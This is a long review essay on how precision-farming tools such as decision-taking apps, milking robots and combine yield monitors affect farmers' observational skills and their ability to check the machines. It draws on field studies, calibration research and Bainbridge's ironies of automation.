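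The survey gives little support to Gardezi and Stock's further claim of a new ideal, the farmer who adopts technology first. About 62% of respondents said that having the most up-to-date equipment was unimportant or only slightly important to being a good farmer. Only 8% called it important, and nobody called it very important. The technology developers rated it higher than the farmers did, so the people selling the equipment may hold this ideal more than farmers do. The survey was also taken only once, so it can't show that anyone's ideal has changed.

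At least two papers draw on the focus groups, and a third apparently does too, since Ogunyiola and colleagues also report on six groups held in the two states that autumn. Where the papers agree, they therefore provide only one piece of evidence. An extension worker in Vermont said that the best farmers are "observational data collectors, every single minute of every single day". Ogunyiola and Gardezi interpret this as describing a role model, while Gardezi and Stock interpret it as a sign that farmers have submitted to the logic of algorithms. The remark could equally describe a farmer with no computer who constantly watches the crop.

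### From tools that inform to tools that decide

These studies mostly treat precision tools as a group, although a weather forecast and a driverless tractor affect a farmer's knowledge differently. Stone places digital farming tools on a continuum by how much of the decision they take over. His examples come mainly from countries where companies and charities are bringing such tools to smallholders. He doesn't spell out what each tool leaves for the farmer to judge, but this follows fairly directly from how the tool works.

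| What the tool does | Example | What the farmer still judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gives general information | Internet kiosks in India with weather, crop prices and pest outbreaks | What the news means for this farm |
| Connects farmers with one another | Videos made by farmers and shared through the organisation Digital Green | Whether a method would suit this land |
| Answers a farmer's question | PlantVillage Nuru, a phone app in Tanzania and Kenya that diagnoses crop diseases | When a plant looks wrong, and whether the diagnosis fits |
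| Sends advice unasked | Phone messages in Nigeria timed to the cropping calendar, some urging farmers to buy pesticides | Whether the advice applies, and whether to follow it |
| Prescribes what to buy | A Mexican project that selects maize seed by criteria farmers can't see | Whether to accept the choice |
| Tailors advice to data from the farm | An Indian project that analyses photographs of each plot, and also uses them to assess creditworthiness | Whether to follow advice when a lender may be watching |
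| Manages work in the field | Satellite-based water management for fruit growers in South Africa | Whether the settings and results make sense |
| Does the work without a driver | Autonomous tractors | Whether to stop the machine |

Stone calls tools that take over decisions using data from individual farms "surveillance agriculture". He expects them to interfere with both environmental and social learning among farmers. Environmental learning gets harder when farmers follow unexplained instructions from an algorithm, because they can no longer vary one thing and see what happens. Social learning suffers because advice calculated for one field is useless to the farmer next door. If the best farmer in a village starts following personalised instructions, the neighbours can't copy her without buying the service too.

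In Stone's account, these are replaced by didactic learning, or instruction from outsiders whose interests never fully match the farmer's. He counts governments, charities and universities among these outsiders, as well as seed companies. As a warning, he cites Bali, where rice farmers had long agreed among themselves when to plant. Experts of the Green Revolution, the campaign that spread high-yielding crops from the 1960s, persuaded them to ignore those arrangements. Pests multiplied, because leaving neighbouring fields fallow at the same time had kept pest numbers down. An individual farmer, or an adviser looking at one farm, could easily have missed what the shared schedule was for.

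The seed fads in Warangal showed that outside advice is not always worse than local habit. The founders of Digital Green have cited Stone's study of those fads to argue that farmers need better information from outside. Stone objects that outside instruction helped cause the confusion. Both could be right, since a farmer bombarded with sales talk might still benefit from an honest trial.

Stone's scale measures who makes the decision, but an overseer's knowledge also depends on whether the farmer still sees the conditions and the results. Automatic steering takes over a task completely, so it belongs towards the far end of the scale. Yet an Australian arable farmer told Nettle and Ingram that it spared him 12 to 14 hours a day of concentrating on the edge of the crop and let him attend to other things. He could have become a better observer of his fields, even if he may also have become a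 worse driver. A satellite image of plant health only provides information, so it belongs near the harmless end, but a farmer who relies on it instead of walking the fields may come to know the crop less well.

The greatest risk to farmers' knowledge should come from tools that take over both the observation and the decision and leave no understandable record of what they did. A variable-rate system might do this if the farmer never sees the map, doesn't know the formula and hires a contractor to do the spreading. The same system could teach a farmer a good deal about the field if the farmer sees the map, knows the formula and can compare the map with a harvest record. This prediction follows from how people learn, but researchers have not yet tested it by comparing farmers who use different kinds of tool.

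### Deskilling or reskilling

Scholars who expect deskilling start from the history of farming. Miles calls precision agriculture "less a revolution than an evolution" (quoted in Stone) and compares it to the mechanization of tools and everyday tasks in the nineteenth century. On this view, software continues the deskilling that hybrid seed and pesticides began. The companies that sell the software also have a clear motive to deskill farmers, since a farmer who can't do without a service will keep paying for it.

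The pace of change, one of Stone's three obstacles to learning, also supports this side. In Gardezi and Stock's survey, more than two-thirds of the technology developers agreed that keeping up with precision agriculture was like a never-ending treadmill for farmers. Only nine developers took part in the focus groups, but they had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty of using their own products.

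The evidence for reskilling comes from farmers who use the tools. Nettle and Ingram contrast the retraining they found with the usual emphasis on deskilling, and the Dutch interviews also describe people who have successfully combined data with experience. This is stronger evidence than Stone offers on surveillance agriculture, since he presents no new data and calls his analysis speculative. He does describe an Indian project in which experts in the city diagnosed cotton problems from photographs. It won awards and press attention, but the farmers refused to pay when it began to charge, so they had evidently kept enough judgement to decide what the advice was worth to them.

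The two sides are mostly talking about different farmers, so they disagree less than they seem to. Stone worries chiefly about peasants with under 5 hectares, who can't absorb the losses of a bad year and who learn farming as a group. The British, Australian and Dutch farmers have more capital, and many already bought advice. They could be gaining skills while smallholders in Odisha or Nigeria lose their means of learning them.

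The two sides also have different skills in mind. A farmer who learns to make maps or manage data files gains a real skill, and may be better at spotting a corrupted record, but may still have become worse at noticing a sick patch of crop without a screen. Interviews can show the first kind of skill, because people know whether they have learned to use a program. But farmers who have become worse at noticing sick crops will miss them without knowing it, and may sincerely report that nothing has changed.

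It also matters when farmers start using the tools. Those who say the tools built on their knowledge must already have had some, and many probably gained it by walking fields before the tools arrived. Nettle and Ingram also heard that the tools help new owners and inexperienced staff get by with less skill. The Australian dairy manager said of this, "sometimes it takes away the thinking". A beginner who gets good results this way may never gain the knowledge that older farmers use to check the data.

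## Milking robots and what dairy farmers know about their cows

When people did the milking, they saw every cow two or three times a day, whether or not they were looking for illness. Farmers with a milking robot can still check on their cows, but they have to decide to do it. These robots are now common in parts of northern Europe. By 2021 nearly 27% of Finnish dairy farms had them, according to Kaarlenkaski, who did fieldwork on farms that use them.

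### What the robot does and what it reports

A cow walks into the robot's stall on her own, usually because there is feed in it. A radio tag identifies her, and the software checks when she was last milked. If she is due, a robotic arm finds her teats with sensors and attaches the cups. The machine milks each quarter of the udder separately, then opens a gate to let her out and cleans itself for the next cow (Business Wales, *Robotic milking and cattle welfare*). *Re-capturing bovine life* (Holloway, Bear and Wilkinson, 2014) describes a robot as serving about 60 cows and costing roughly £80,000.

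At each visit the robot records how much milk the cow gave and how long it had been since her last milking. More advanced models also test the milk for signs of mastitis, an inflammation of the udder usually caused by infection. These signs include a rise in the milk's electrical conductivity and a high count of somatic cells, which are mostly white blood cells. Some systems also measure fat and protein, and the EU CAP Network notes that the ratio between them gives a clue to the cow's metabolic state.

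The software turns these records into lists. One list shows the cows that are overdue for milking, so that somebody can fetch them. Farmers can adjust the criteria, and UW–Madison Extension's *Encouraging voluntary visits in automatic milking systems* warns that overly strict settings produce long lists. Other lists show cows that may be ill. The manufacturer Lely advertises early notifications of suspected mastitis, ketosis (a metabolic disorder) and other diseases.

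### What a milker could notice

In a conventional parlour, cows come in from the barn or field in groups. The milker cleans each udder, checks a little of the milk and attaches the cups. *Bovine and human becomings in histories of dairy technologies* (Holloway and Bear, 2017) quotes a vet called Barron, who took part in BBC discussions on cattle farming in the Second World War era. He recommended drawing some milk from every quarter of the udder into a strip cup before attaching the machine, because otherwise the milker might overlook mastitis.

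Milkers also notice signs that aren't on any checklist. Holloway, Wilkinson and Bear (2014), in *Robotic milking technologies and renegotiating situated ethical relationships on UK dairy farms*, describe a Yorkshire farmer they call David, who milks about 300 cows in a parlour. Cows tend to come in for milking in the same order each day. When one that is usually at the front turns up at the back, or her udder is slack, David suspects a problem. He puts cows that are behaving oddly in a separate pen and takes their temperature, though some turn out only to be in season. This is a clear example of situated knowledge, because a cow's place in the queue is informative only to someone who knows where she usually stands.

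David says he can recognise every animal, but he has little time to look at them. He wants no cow to stand waiting for more than two hours. If the whole herd went through in that time, a single milker would average 24 seconds per cow. Holloway and Bear point out that in pictures of modern parlours, rows of tails and udders almost hide the cows from the pit where the milker works. The milker can inspect udders and milk well from there but can't easily watch how a cow walks. *Evaluation of 'In-Parlour Scoring' (IPS) to Detect Lameness in Dairy Cows*, an Austrian test of scoring lameness during milking, notes that when cows are standing, severe lameness is easier to identify than milder forms.

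On a farm with a robot, much of this work moves to the computer. De Koning says the biggest change is in the nature of the labour, with frequent checks of attention lists replacing physical milking. A study of 107 European farms found an average time saving of only around 20%. As early as 2000, Curtis's *ROBOTICTOPICS INMIND* quoted Albert Meijering, a Dutch research head, as saying that health problems were harder to detect because farmers no longer saw their cows twice a day.

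### What farmers with robots say

Holloway, Wilkinson and Bear interviewed 24 British dairy farmers and observed and filmed work on three farms. Robot manufacturers had suggested the 12 farmers who used robots, so these farmers may have been more satisfied than most. The researchers asked each of them to recommend a neighbour with a milking parlour. A farmer who had used both systems said that a robot would pick up mastitis or a drop in milk, but could not see whether a cow was bright, alert and chewing the cud.

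The farmers disagreed about how to use the time the robots saved. Some thought they should spend it watching the cows. A farmer with a parlour called that "madness" because he saw no point in automating a job just to stand in the cowshed. One robot owner tried to stay out of the shed because the cows seemed to do better when left alone. Staying out may well be good for the cows, but it gives the farmer fewer chances to notice an ill one and is a step towards the habit Visser warned about, no longer entering the barn.

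In *Care in digital farming*, Lundström (2022) reports a Swedish study she carried out with her colleague Lindblom. They interviewed nine farmers, four advisers and two representatives of robot companies, and visited three farms for an hour or two each. They also analysed questionnaires from 188 robot owners, 154 of whom had previously milked conventionally.

Almost 90% of the owners said that the robot's data had increased their knowledge of individual cows, at least to some extent. Nearly 70% of those who had used both systems also said that a robot farm needed more of what farmers call the stockperson's eye, the ability to tell how an animal is doing by looking at her. Only a few per cent thought it needed less. Both findings can be true because a farmer may learn more about a cow's milk from the robot but have to make a special effort to see the cow.

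The farmers interviewed were divided in the same way. One, whose robot supplier had taught the farm which lists to check each morning and night, said, "We identify sick cows really quickly". Another said the system worked well "if you want to be half a day too late all the time". This farmer complained that the data arrive only when a cow visits the robot or a feeding station, and that a sick cow stays away from both.

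A cow that stops visiting the robot will eventually appear on the list of cows to fetch. With twice-daily milking, milkers also saw each cow only about every half day, so the robot may not be much slower to reveal a problem. But a milker could look at the cow, whereas a missed visit doesn't show why she stayed away. She might be ill, or a dominant cow might be blocking her way to the robot.

Farmers also learned to notice new things. During one visit, a farmer stopped talking because she could hear that the robot had a problem, and added that her husband couldn't hear it. This is skilling in Stone's sense, although she had learned to recognise trouble with the machine rather than with the cows.

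The Swedish survey can't show whether anyone's eye for cows had become worse, because Lundström and Lindblom asked owners how much a robot farm needs that skill but didn't test whether the owners still had it. They recruited the owners through the robot companies' newsletters and a Facebook group, so they couldn't calculate a response rate. They also acknowledge that people who have made a large investment may dwell on its advantages.

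### Sorting the alerts

A simple calculation shows why a farmer still has to judge whether a cow is ill. Suppose that 2 cows in a herd of 100 are ill, and that a hypothetical alarm catches 80% of ill cows and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones.

- **Ill cows flagged:** 80% of 2, or 1.6 on average.
- **Healthy cows flagged:** 2% of 98, or 1.96.
- **Ill cows missed:** 20% of 2, or 0.4.

Only 45% of the alerts (1.6 out of 3.56) are real, even though the alarm wrongly flags just 2% of healthy cows. Healthy cows outnumber ill ones 49 to 1, so even this small error rate produces more false alerts than real ones. A farmer who treated every flagged cow would be treating a healthy animal more than half the time, but one who learned to ignore the alerts would miss most of the illness.

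A more sensitive alarm also flags more healthy cows. In a herd of 100 with two ill cows, an alarm that caught 95% of ill cows but wrongly flagged 10% of healthy ones would give an average of 1.9 true alerts and 9.8 false ones. The farmer would have to examine about twelve cows to find the two ill ones.

Finding the sick cows that the alarm missed is much harder than checking the ones it flagged. In the first version of the example, about 96 cows are unflagged, and only about 1 in 240 of them is ill. A farmer who walks through the barn looking for a sick cow the alarm missed will nearly always find nothing, so the walk is easy to drop. With parlour milking, farmers saw their cows whether or not they thought it worthwhile to look, because the cows had to come in anyway.

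### How good was the farmer's eye?

All this assumes that farmers used to be good at spotting ill cows, and there are reasons to doubt it. Complaints that machines come between farmers and their animals are much older than robots. Holloway and Bear trace them back to the switch from hand milking to machines. Farmers still milked 90% of UK herds by hand in 1939, but machines had taken over in 85% by 1961. John Seymour, who promoted self-sufficiency, wrote lovingly of resting his head against his cow's flank, and thought milking 100 animals by machine was tedious and joyless. David now defends machine milking in a parlour as the way to stay close to cows. Something may have been lost each time, but people who idealise whatever they grew up with would make the same complaints. Hand milking also had problems with mastitis, particularly where hygiene was poor.

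Lameness is a good test of what farmers know about their cows, because trained people can score how a cow walks and compare the result with what the farmer believes. In the largest such comparison among these studies, Jensen, Oehm and colleagues (2022), in *German Farmers' Awareness of Lameness in Their Dairy Herds*, sent vets to 765 farms in three regions. The vets scored about 85,000 cows on their gait, or on how they stood if the farm kept them tied. The farmers, who knew the cows would be scored, estimated how many of them were lame or did not walk soundly.

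| Region | Average herd (cows) | Lame according to vets (median) | Lame according to farmers (median) | Farmer's estimate as a share of the vets' figure (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 105 | 23.1% | 9.5% | 42.9% |
| East | 355 | 39.1% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| South | 45 | 23.2% | 7.1% | 30.0% |

Fifty-eight farmers said they had no lame cows, but on twelve of those farms the vets found that at least a quarter of the herd was lame. Farmers underestimated lameness even in smaller herds, where it is easier to know each animal. In the south, where the average herd had 45 cows, the typical farmer's estimate was less than a third of the vets' figure. Affection for the animals did not seem to help either. Farmers who agreed that seeing a cow in pain affected them were aware of a smaller share of their lame cows than those who disagreed or were undecided, though this was one of many associations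 the researchers tested.

The vets agreed with one another only moderately when they scored the same cows, but random disagreement could hardly explain why the farmers' figures were so much lower. A stricter definition could, since farmers may call a cow lame only when it can barely walk. However, *Lameness in Beef Cattle*, a small British study of beef farmers' estimates, suggests that definitions explain little of the gap. The farmers' estimates averaged 7 percentage points below the researcher's, and were still 6 points below once the farmers knew the scoring system.

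A more serious limitation is that Jensen and colleagues compared only totals. They did not ask farmers to point out the lame cows, so a farmer who said 10% might have had the wrong animals in mind. The comparison therefore gives neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate, and it measures what farmers believed about the herd more than what they could see when they looked. Those beliefs were somewhat informative, because farmers with more lame cows tended to give higher estimates.

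Other research supports this. In studies summarised by the 2019 review *Dairy Farmers' Perceptions of and Actions in Relation to Lameness Management*, farmers reported that 0 to 20% of their cows were lame, while trained scorers found 1.2 to 64%. The review also describes a more direct test of the ability to see lameness, in which farmers, vets and livestock drivers scored cows on video. The farmers were the least consistent when they scored the same cows again. In another study, the farmers' figures matched the researcher's only for severely lame cows.

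Farmers' unaided knowledge of lameness was therefore often poor, so losing some of it would be a smaller loss than talk of a stockperson's eye implies. However, lameness may be unusually hard to recognize by eye. It is common and can develop slowly, and a farmer who sees a quarter of the herd walking badly every day may come to regard that as normal. David detects sudden changes in cows he knows. He could be excellent at spotting a cow that fell ill overnight and still overlook one that has been slightly lame for months, and the lameness surveys test only the ability to spot lameness.

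Jensen and colleagues did not examine the milking system as a factor, so their results can't show whether farmers with robots notice fewer lame cows than farmers with parlours.

### What sensors add and leave out

If farmers miss more than half of their lame cows, a sensor has plenty of room to do better. The EU CAP Network reports a 35% increase in early detections of lameness in a European project on dairy sensors. Part of that increase could come from flagging more cows overall, including sound ones, so false alarms matter too. But even an imperfect alarm could help a farmer who believes the herd has no lame cows, because it gives the farmer a reason to watch the cows walk.

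A sensor can't help with things it wasn't built to measure. Hogenboom et al. (2019) point out that without a milker to look at the teats, a robot may clean them less effectively before milking. Without anyone suggesting it, one Swedish farmer began washing the outside of the robot's teat cups once a day with hot water and washing-up liquid, instead of just hot water. Afterwards, milk quality improved markedly and there were no new cases of mastitis.

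Sometimes the farmer has to explain a problem that the data reveal. Simon, a Yorkshire farmer who milked 120 cows with robots, told Holloway and colleagues about two cows that never went to be milked unless he fetched them. Because they gave plenty of milk, he was sure that they were not lame or otherwise unwell, and he concluded that they were "just lazy". He may have been right, but farmers tend to miss lameness, and a good milk yield does not rule out a mild case. The robot could show him that the cows were staying away, but finding out why would have taken someone who was good at judging how a cow walks.

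## How a farmer notices that a yield map is wrong

A yield map is harder to check than a milking robot's report. A farmer who doubts the robot's report can go and look at the cow, but by the time anyone reads a yield map, the combine has already cut the crop. The farmer has to judge the map from what they know about the machine, the land and the day of the harvest.

### From grain to map

A combine cuts the crop with its header, the wide attachment at the front, then threshes out the grain and lifts it on an elevator to a tank. *Yield Mapping Hardware Components for Grains and Cotton Using On-the-Go Monitoring Systems*, by Barocco, Lee and Hortman, describes two common ways of measuring the flow of grain, both of which infer its weight without weighing it. In one, the grain strikes a plate at the top of the elevator, a load cell behind the plate turns the pressure into a voltage, and a computer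 converts the voltage into kilograms per second. In the other, a light shining across the elevator shows how high the grain is piled on each paddle.

The computer also has to work out how much ground the grain came from. It gets the speed from satellite positioning or from a sensor on the drive shaft. The cutting width is usually whatever the operator typed in. The calculation is then:

yield (tonnes per hectare) = 10 × flow (kg/s) ÷ [speed (m/s) × width (m)]

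Speed times width gives the area cut each second. Dividing the grain flow, in kilograms per second, by that area gives the yield in kilograms per square metre, and multiplying by 10 converts it to tonnes per hectare. Real systems also adjust for moisture, because wet grain weighs more.

Suppose a field yields the same everywhere, and a combine with a 9-metre header crosses it at 1.5 metres per second. If 15 kilograms of grain reach the sensor each second, the yield is 10 × 15 ÷ (1.5 × 9), or 11.1 tonnes per hectare. When the driver speeds up to 2 metres per second, the flow rises to 20 kilograms per second and the true yield is still 11.1. But if the sensor reads 10% high at the faster flow, it records 22 kilograms per second, the computer calculates a yield of 12.2, and the map shows better land where the driver only sped up.

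This happened to one of the farmers Visser interviewed. Visser told Smith that the displayed yield per square metre rose when the farmer drove a bit faster and fell when he slowed down, so he concluded that the system had a bug. He noticed it because he was in the cab, watching the number as he changed speed. Someone who saw only the finished map would have had no reason to question 12.2 tonnes in a field that averages 11.

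Braking causes a cruder error. Grain reaches the sensor several seconds after the combine cuts the crop, so it keeps arriving after the machine slows. If the speed drops suddenly to 0.5 metres per second while 15 kilograms a second are still coming through, the formula gives 33.3 tonnes per hectare. This spike is three times as high as the surrounding readings, so it is easy to see and delete.

The same delay puts readings in the wrong place. CropWatch's *Yield Monitoring and Mapping*, a guide from the University of Nebraska, gives a typical delay of 10 to 12 seconds for grain. At 1.5 metres per second, the combine travels 18 metres in 12 seconds, so the software has to shift each reading back by that distance. Neighbouring passes often run in opposite directions, so a wrong shift moves their readings opposite ways, and a straight edge between good and poor crop appears as a zigzag. Mississippi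 State University Extension's *Improving Accuracy of Yield Maps Through Calibration and Post-Harvest Data Processing* (2025) includes a map with this zigzag along a waterway, even though the software had applied its default delay.

### Calibration and cleaning

To calibrate the flow sensor, the operator harvests a load, weighs it on a scale and enters the true weight. Most plate sensors need several loads harvested at different rates, because the voltage does not rise in proportion to the flow. In the worked example, if the farmer had calibrated with a single load at 15 kilograms per second, the sensor would have matched the scale exactly at that rate but still read 10% high at 20 kilograms per second.

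One calibration doesn't last all season. Ohio State University Extension's *Tips for Calibrating Grain Yield Monitors* (2024) suggests recalibrating when the temperature changes by more than 10 degrees, when the grain's density changes noticeably, or after anyone tightens the elevator chain. It also says to inspect the plate before harvest, since some have had holes worn in them.

After the harvest, software, or a person using it, cleans the data by removing readings from turns, the first and last seconds of each pass, and sudden changes of speed. Mississippi State University Extension says that no single protocol suits every field, and that the user's experience in reading the patterns on the map has to guide the work. Some farmers pay a company to do it. However, Purdue Extension's *Identify and Eliminate “Gremlins” From Yield Monitor Data* warns that a cloud service may store a combine's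 uploaded data without cleaning them.

### How large the errors are

Calibration errors ranged from 6% to 58% on a sample of Mississippi combines in the 2023 and 2024 harvests. Mississippi State University Extension also cites studies in which 13% to 27% of the data contained errors that cleaning should remove.

Drewry (2024), in *Development of best practices for collection and post-processing of yield monitor data*, compared the weight that each of ten combines recorded in 2023 with the weight of the same load in a weigh wagon. In the worst case, the combine recorded 3,043 pounds of soybeans and the wagon showed 7,260. Drewry writes that the uncalibrated monitors overestimated the harvest by an average of 31%, but nine of the ten readings in the table were too low. The 31% is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction.

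These figures from ten uncalibrated machines show how far off a monitor can be without recent calibration. According to Ohio State University Extension, an operator who follows good practice can get most modern displays to within 1%.

A large error can be harmless if it is the same across the whole field. If a sensor reads 30% low everywhere, the best part of the field still looks best, and the farmer will discover the error when selling the grain. Errors that vary within a field are harder to detect because they can cancel out in the total. At one of two research stations where Drewry ran trials, the monitor's average error was 1%, but the largest was 30%. A farmer there who compared the monitor's total with the weight on the scales would have found almost nothing wrong.

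Small areas are also harder to measure than large ones. *An Evaluation of the Response of Yield Monitors and Combines* (2002) compared a plate sensor with an electronic scale in neighbouring strips. The two differed by 2% to 11% over 300 metres and by 5% to 14% over 15 metres, though some of that difference may have been real variation between the strips. Sensors have improved since, but farmers use yield maps mainly to compare small patches, so the problem remains. Visser and colleagues call digital farming "precisely inaccurate" for this sort of reason. People see many finely spaced readings and mistake the detail for accuracy.

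Good calibration can prevent the mistake in the worked example. Gauci, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On-farm experimentation*, alternated stretches of maize with and without nitrogen fertiliser and harvested them at 3.2 and 6.4 kilometres per hour. Speed had no significant effect on the yield estimates as long as the flow stayed within the sensor's calibrated range. Outside that range, both systems they tested overestimated the flow by an average of 23%.

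Faster passes don't always give higher yield estimates. At one of Drewry's stations, the estimated yield was significantly higher at the slower speed, the opposite of what Visser's farmer saw. A farmer therefore can't rely on a general rule about speed and has to learn how a particular machine behaves.

Whether these errors lead to bad decisions depends partly on how someone analyses the data. In *Spatial analysis of yield monitor data*, Griffin, Dobbins and colleagues (2008) analysed five trials that farmers had run on their own land, of such things as seed varieties and fungicides, once with the mapping software's default settings and once after careful cleaning. Cleaning changed the recommendation in three of the five trials when they used a simple method that compared each reading with its nearest neighbours, but in none when they used a more demanding method that drew on many more neighbours.

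Using several years of maps helps in a similar way, and CropWatch advises using at least five. If the false patch of 12.2 tonnes appeared in only one year out of five, the average for that spot would be 11.3 tonnes, just 2% too high. But averaging would not help if the driver sped up on the same flat stretch every autumn.

### What a farmer has to know

Visser and colleagues argue that talk of ultra-precise technology overlooks the work farmers do to make it accurate. They divide this work into calibration, corroboration and interpretation. Calibration is the weighing and adjusting described above. Corroboration means comparing the readings with other evidence, as the farmer did when he slowed down to see whether the yield would fall. Interpretation means deciding what a reading says about the crop. By contrast, Legal Planet reports that the president of the European Agricultural Machinery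 Association called farmers "one of the weakest components" of digital agriculture.

He was partly right, since operators do type in the wrong width and skip calibrations. Veal (2006), in *Enhanced Grain Crop Yield Monitor Accuracy Through Sensor Fusion and Post-Processing Algorithms*, found that an operator could introduce yield errors of 15% through the cutting width alone. Suppose the 9-metre header is cutting only 6 metres of crop at the narrow end of a field, and nobody has changed the setting. The combine moves at 1.5 metres per second and collects 10 kilograms a second, so the true yield is still 11.1 tonnes per hectare, but the computer divides by 9 metres instead of 6 and records 7.4.

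The table sets out what a farmer would need to know to catch each kind of error, and whether software could catch it instead.

| What went wrong | What the farmer needs to know | Could software catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor misreads faster flows, so yield changes with speed | Where the driver sped up, and that the crop there was no different | Often, because the log includes speed |
| The combine braked and the yield spiked | That the driver stopped, perhaps for a blockage | Yes, with a simple filter |
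| The header was only partly full, so a strip looks poor | Where the field narrows | Usually, if the positioning is accurate |
| The delay setting is wrong, so edges zigzag | Where the waterway or soil boundary really runs | Often, by trying settings until the edges line up |
| The combine was working on a slope | How steep the ground is and which way the combine was going | Partly, with a slope sensor |
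| The plate is worn or has a hole in it | What the plate should look like | It may detect wrong weights, but somebody has to find the cause |
| The map has the wrong seed variety on it | What was planted where | Only if there is a correct planting record |
| The sensor counted mud as potatoes | How wet the ground was, and what that land normally yields | Not from the flow reading alone |

Software has already taken over some of these jobs, including sensor calibration, which Visser and colleagues count among the farmer's essential contributions. In *Analysis of Combine Grain Yield Monitoring Systems*, Morgan (2020) tested a combine that recalibrated its own flow sensor during the wheat harvest. Its yield estimates were 97.8% accurate on average, compared with 94.4% when the operator calibrated the sensor by hand. With the automatic system, no one had to stop and find a scale at the busiest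 time of the year.

To correct for cutting width, Veal wrote a program that uses the combine's positions to calculate how much ground it actually harvested. Many newer monitors adjust the width automatically when passes overlap. But a monitor with a poor satellite signal may detect an overlap that isn't there, reduce the width, and overestimate the yield.

Slopes are harder to correct for. Grain hits the plate with more force when the combine drives uphill and less when it drives downhill. Morgan cites an experiment on slopes of 6% to 9% in which errors reached 18.2% uphill and 60.7% downhill, and notes that slope sensors reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. A farmer who knows the hill would be suspicious if the yield seemed to depend on which way the combine was driving.

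Software works best when the log records the cause of the error. The log includes speed, so a program can find yields that rise and fall with it. Purdue Extension advises farmers to map speed and cutting width alongside yield and look for such patterns by eye. The log doesn't record mud on the potatoes. A camera or soil sensor might detect it in future, but until then somebody has to remember that the field was wet.

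Most of the knowledge in the table is about the machine and the day's driving. A contractor's driver who had never seen the farm could catch the braking spike or the worn plate. Only the mud, the seed variety, the slope and the waterway require knowledge of that particular land, and a newcomer could learn about the slope and the waterway from a good map. So a farmer who no longer knows the fields well but understands the combine could still catch many errors in a yield map. The errors they missed would tend to be ones that software can't catch either.

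Farmers also need to know the land to decide which readings to keep. A common cleaning filter removes extremely high and low yields as likely errors. But if a corner of the field flooded in spring, its yield may have been close to zero, and the filter could delete the most important readings on the map. A farmer who had seen the water standing there would put them back.

Automatic cleaning misses errors as well. Drewry ran data from 342 soybean fields through two programs. One, which combined automatic cleaning with cleaning by hand, removed an average of 11.1% of the readings and raised the average yield from 68.8 to 71.9 bushels an acre. The other removed 5.7% and left in some overlaps and wrong readings. Drewry recommended the first but warned that automated cleaning would not catch everything. Researchers at Iowa State University have since compared the accuracy of two cleaning algorithms,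 according to Science Societies' *How we process yield monitor data in on-farm experiments matters* (2025). But *Whole-farm yield map datasets*, a study of one farm's maps across seven crops, notes that people rarely validate cleaned data before using them.

A vegetable grower may need to check a yield map more carefully than a maize grower in Iowa with equally modern equipment. Visser and colleagues describe a "precision divide" between growers of staple crops, for whom companies have developed good algorithms, and growers of everything else. Visser told Smith that farmers who grow several crops in neighbouring rows had trouble because nearby crops affected the data.

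### The precision trap

Visser and colleagues fear that farmers who fall into the precision trap of trusting digital data too much will gradually stop checking in this way. These farmers may give up their own observations and non-digital records, and then notice problems only after more damage has been done.

The trap is more about what farmers do than what they can do. A farmer who has stopped weighing loads may still know how, at least until the skill weakens from lack of practice. The trap is also broader than automation bias, which concerns how a person responds to a particular piece of wrong advice or a missing alert.

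Visser and colleagues name three things that make the trap more dangerous.

Anyone who knows the yield formula can trace a spike to a drop in speed or a poor strip to the wrong width. But if a company's program uses a secret method to turn the readings into a recommendation, the farmer can see that the recommendation looks odd but cannot find out which step went wrong.

A farmer can check a yield reading against the weight of the grain, but can't check a forecast before having to act on it. Visser gives the example of satellite software that claims to detect crop disease before a farmer could see it. If the software is wrong and the farmer sprays, the crop stays healthy, just as it would if the disease had been real and the spray had worked. A false alarm can therefore look like a success unless the farmer leaves a strip unsprayed for comparison. Visser considers a missed disease much worse,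 because a farmer who relies on the software may not be in the field to see it.

A hired driver remembers slowing down for a wet hollow, but the owner who reads the yield map in an office wasn't there to see it. Ohio State University Extension recommends taking notes and photographs during harvest to help interpret the maps later, which would give the owner some of what the driver saw.

Visser adds that errors could spread as farms connect more of their devices. In the worked example, a program that set next year's fertiliser in proportion to this year's yield would give the false patch 10% more fertiliser than the rest of the field. The two maps would then agree only because the fertiliser map was made from the yield map.

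### Has anyone seen it happen?

So far the precision trap is a reasoned warning. The study of yield mapping found inaccuracies and efforts by farmers to correct them, but the decline in checking over the years is a prediction. In their article, Visser and colleagues "suggest that there is the danger" of the trap, and in a 2022 conference abstract they write that relying too much on data and algorithms "can lead to" such traps. In the interview, Visser also describes a risk that farmers will sit back and stop visiting the field every week.

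Griffin and colleagues provide a little direct evidence that farmers stop checking yield monitors against other measurements. They interviewed five experienced farmers in the United States and Canada who used the monitors to run trials. Three had given up other ways of measuring yield within a field, such as weigh wagons. A fourth planned to keep using weigh wagons until the monitors became more reliable. The fifth had suffered repeated breakdowns with one brand of monitor and was still cautious. In an earlier study that Griffin and colleagues cite, three of five farmers who used monitors had also stopped weighing the grain from each treatment.

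These farmers had volunteered for the research, had university degrees and sought out statistical advice, so they were probably more careful with data than most. Even so, some of them stopped weighing. But the trap involves both giving up a check and believing the technology is more accurate than it is. If a monitor is properly calibrated, dropping the weigh wagon from a trial may be a sensible way to save time. The farmer who was waiting for better monitors based his trust on their performance rather than overestimating their accuracy.

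It is also unclear why the Mississippi farmers hadn't calibrated the yield monitors on their combines. They may have trusted the monitors so much that they saw no need, or paid so little attention to the yield data that calibration wasn't worth the trouble. In the second case, an error of 58% would have done them little harm. Drewry measured the machines but did not report what the farmers believed about them or how they used the readings.

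## How reliance on automation weakens the ability to check it

It is often hard to tell from outside why someone supervising a machine has stopped checking it, as with the uncalibrated yield monitors. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is an early and influential account of how supervising an automatic system can make people worse at the job. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, and drew on other people's studies rather than running her own.

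### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they still leave the operators any task that they do not know how to automate. The operators usually have to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that people don't practise while they watch it. Experienced operators can bring a plant smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again, and will struggle to tell whether a swing is caused by a fault in the plant or by their own misjudged adjustment. They will also probably be taking over because something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

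Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that they learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises doesn't replace this. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Farmers who walked their fields for years before buying precision tools are in the same position as those supervisors.

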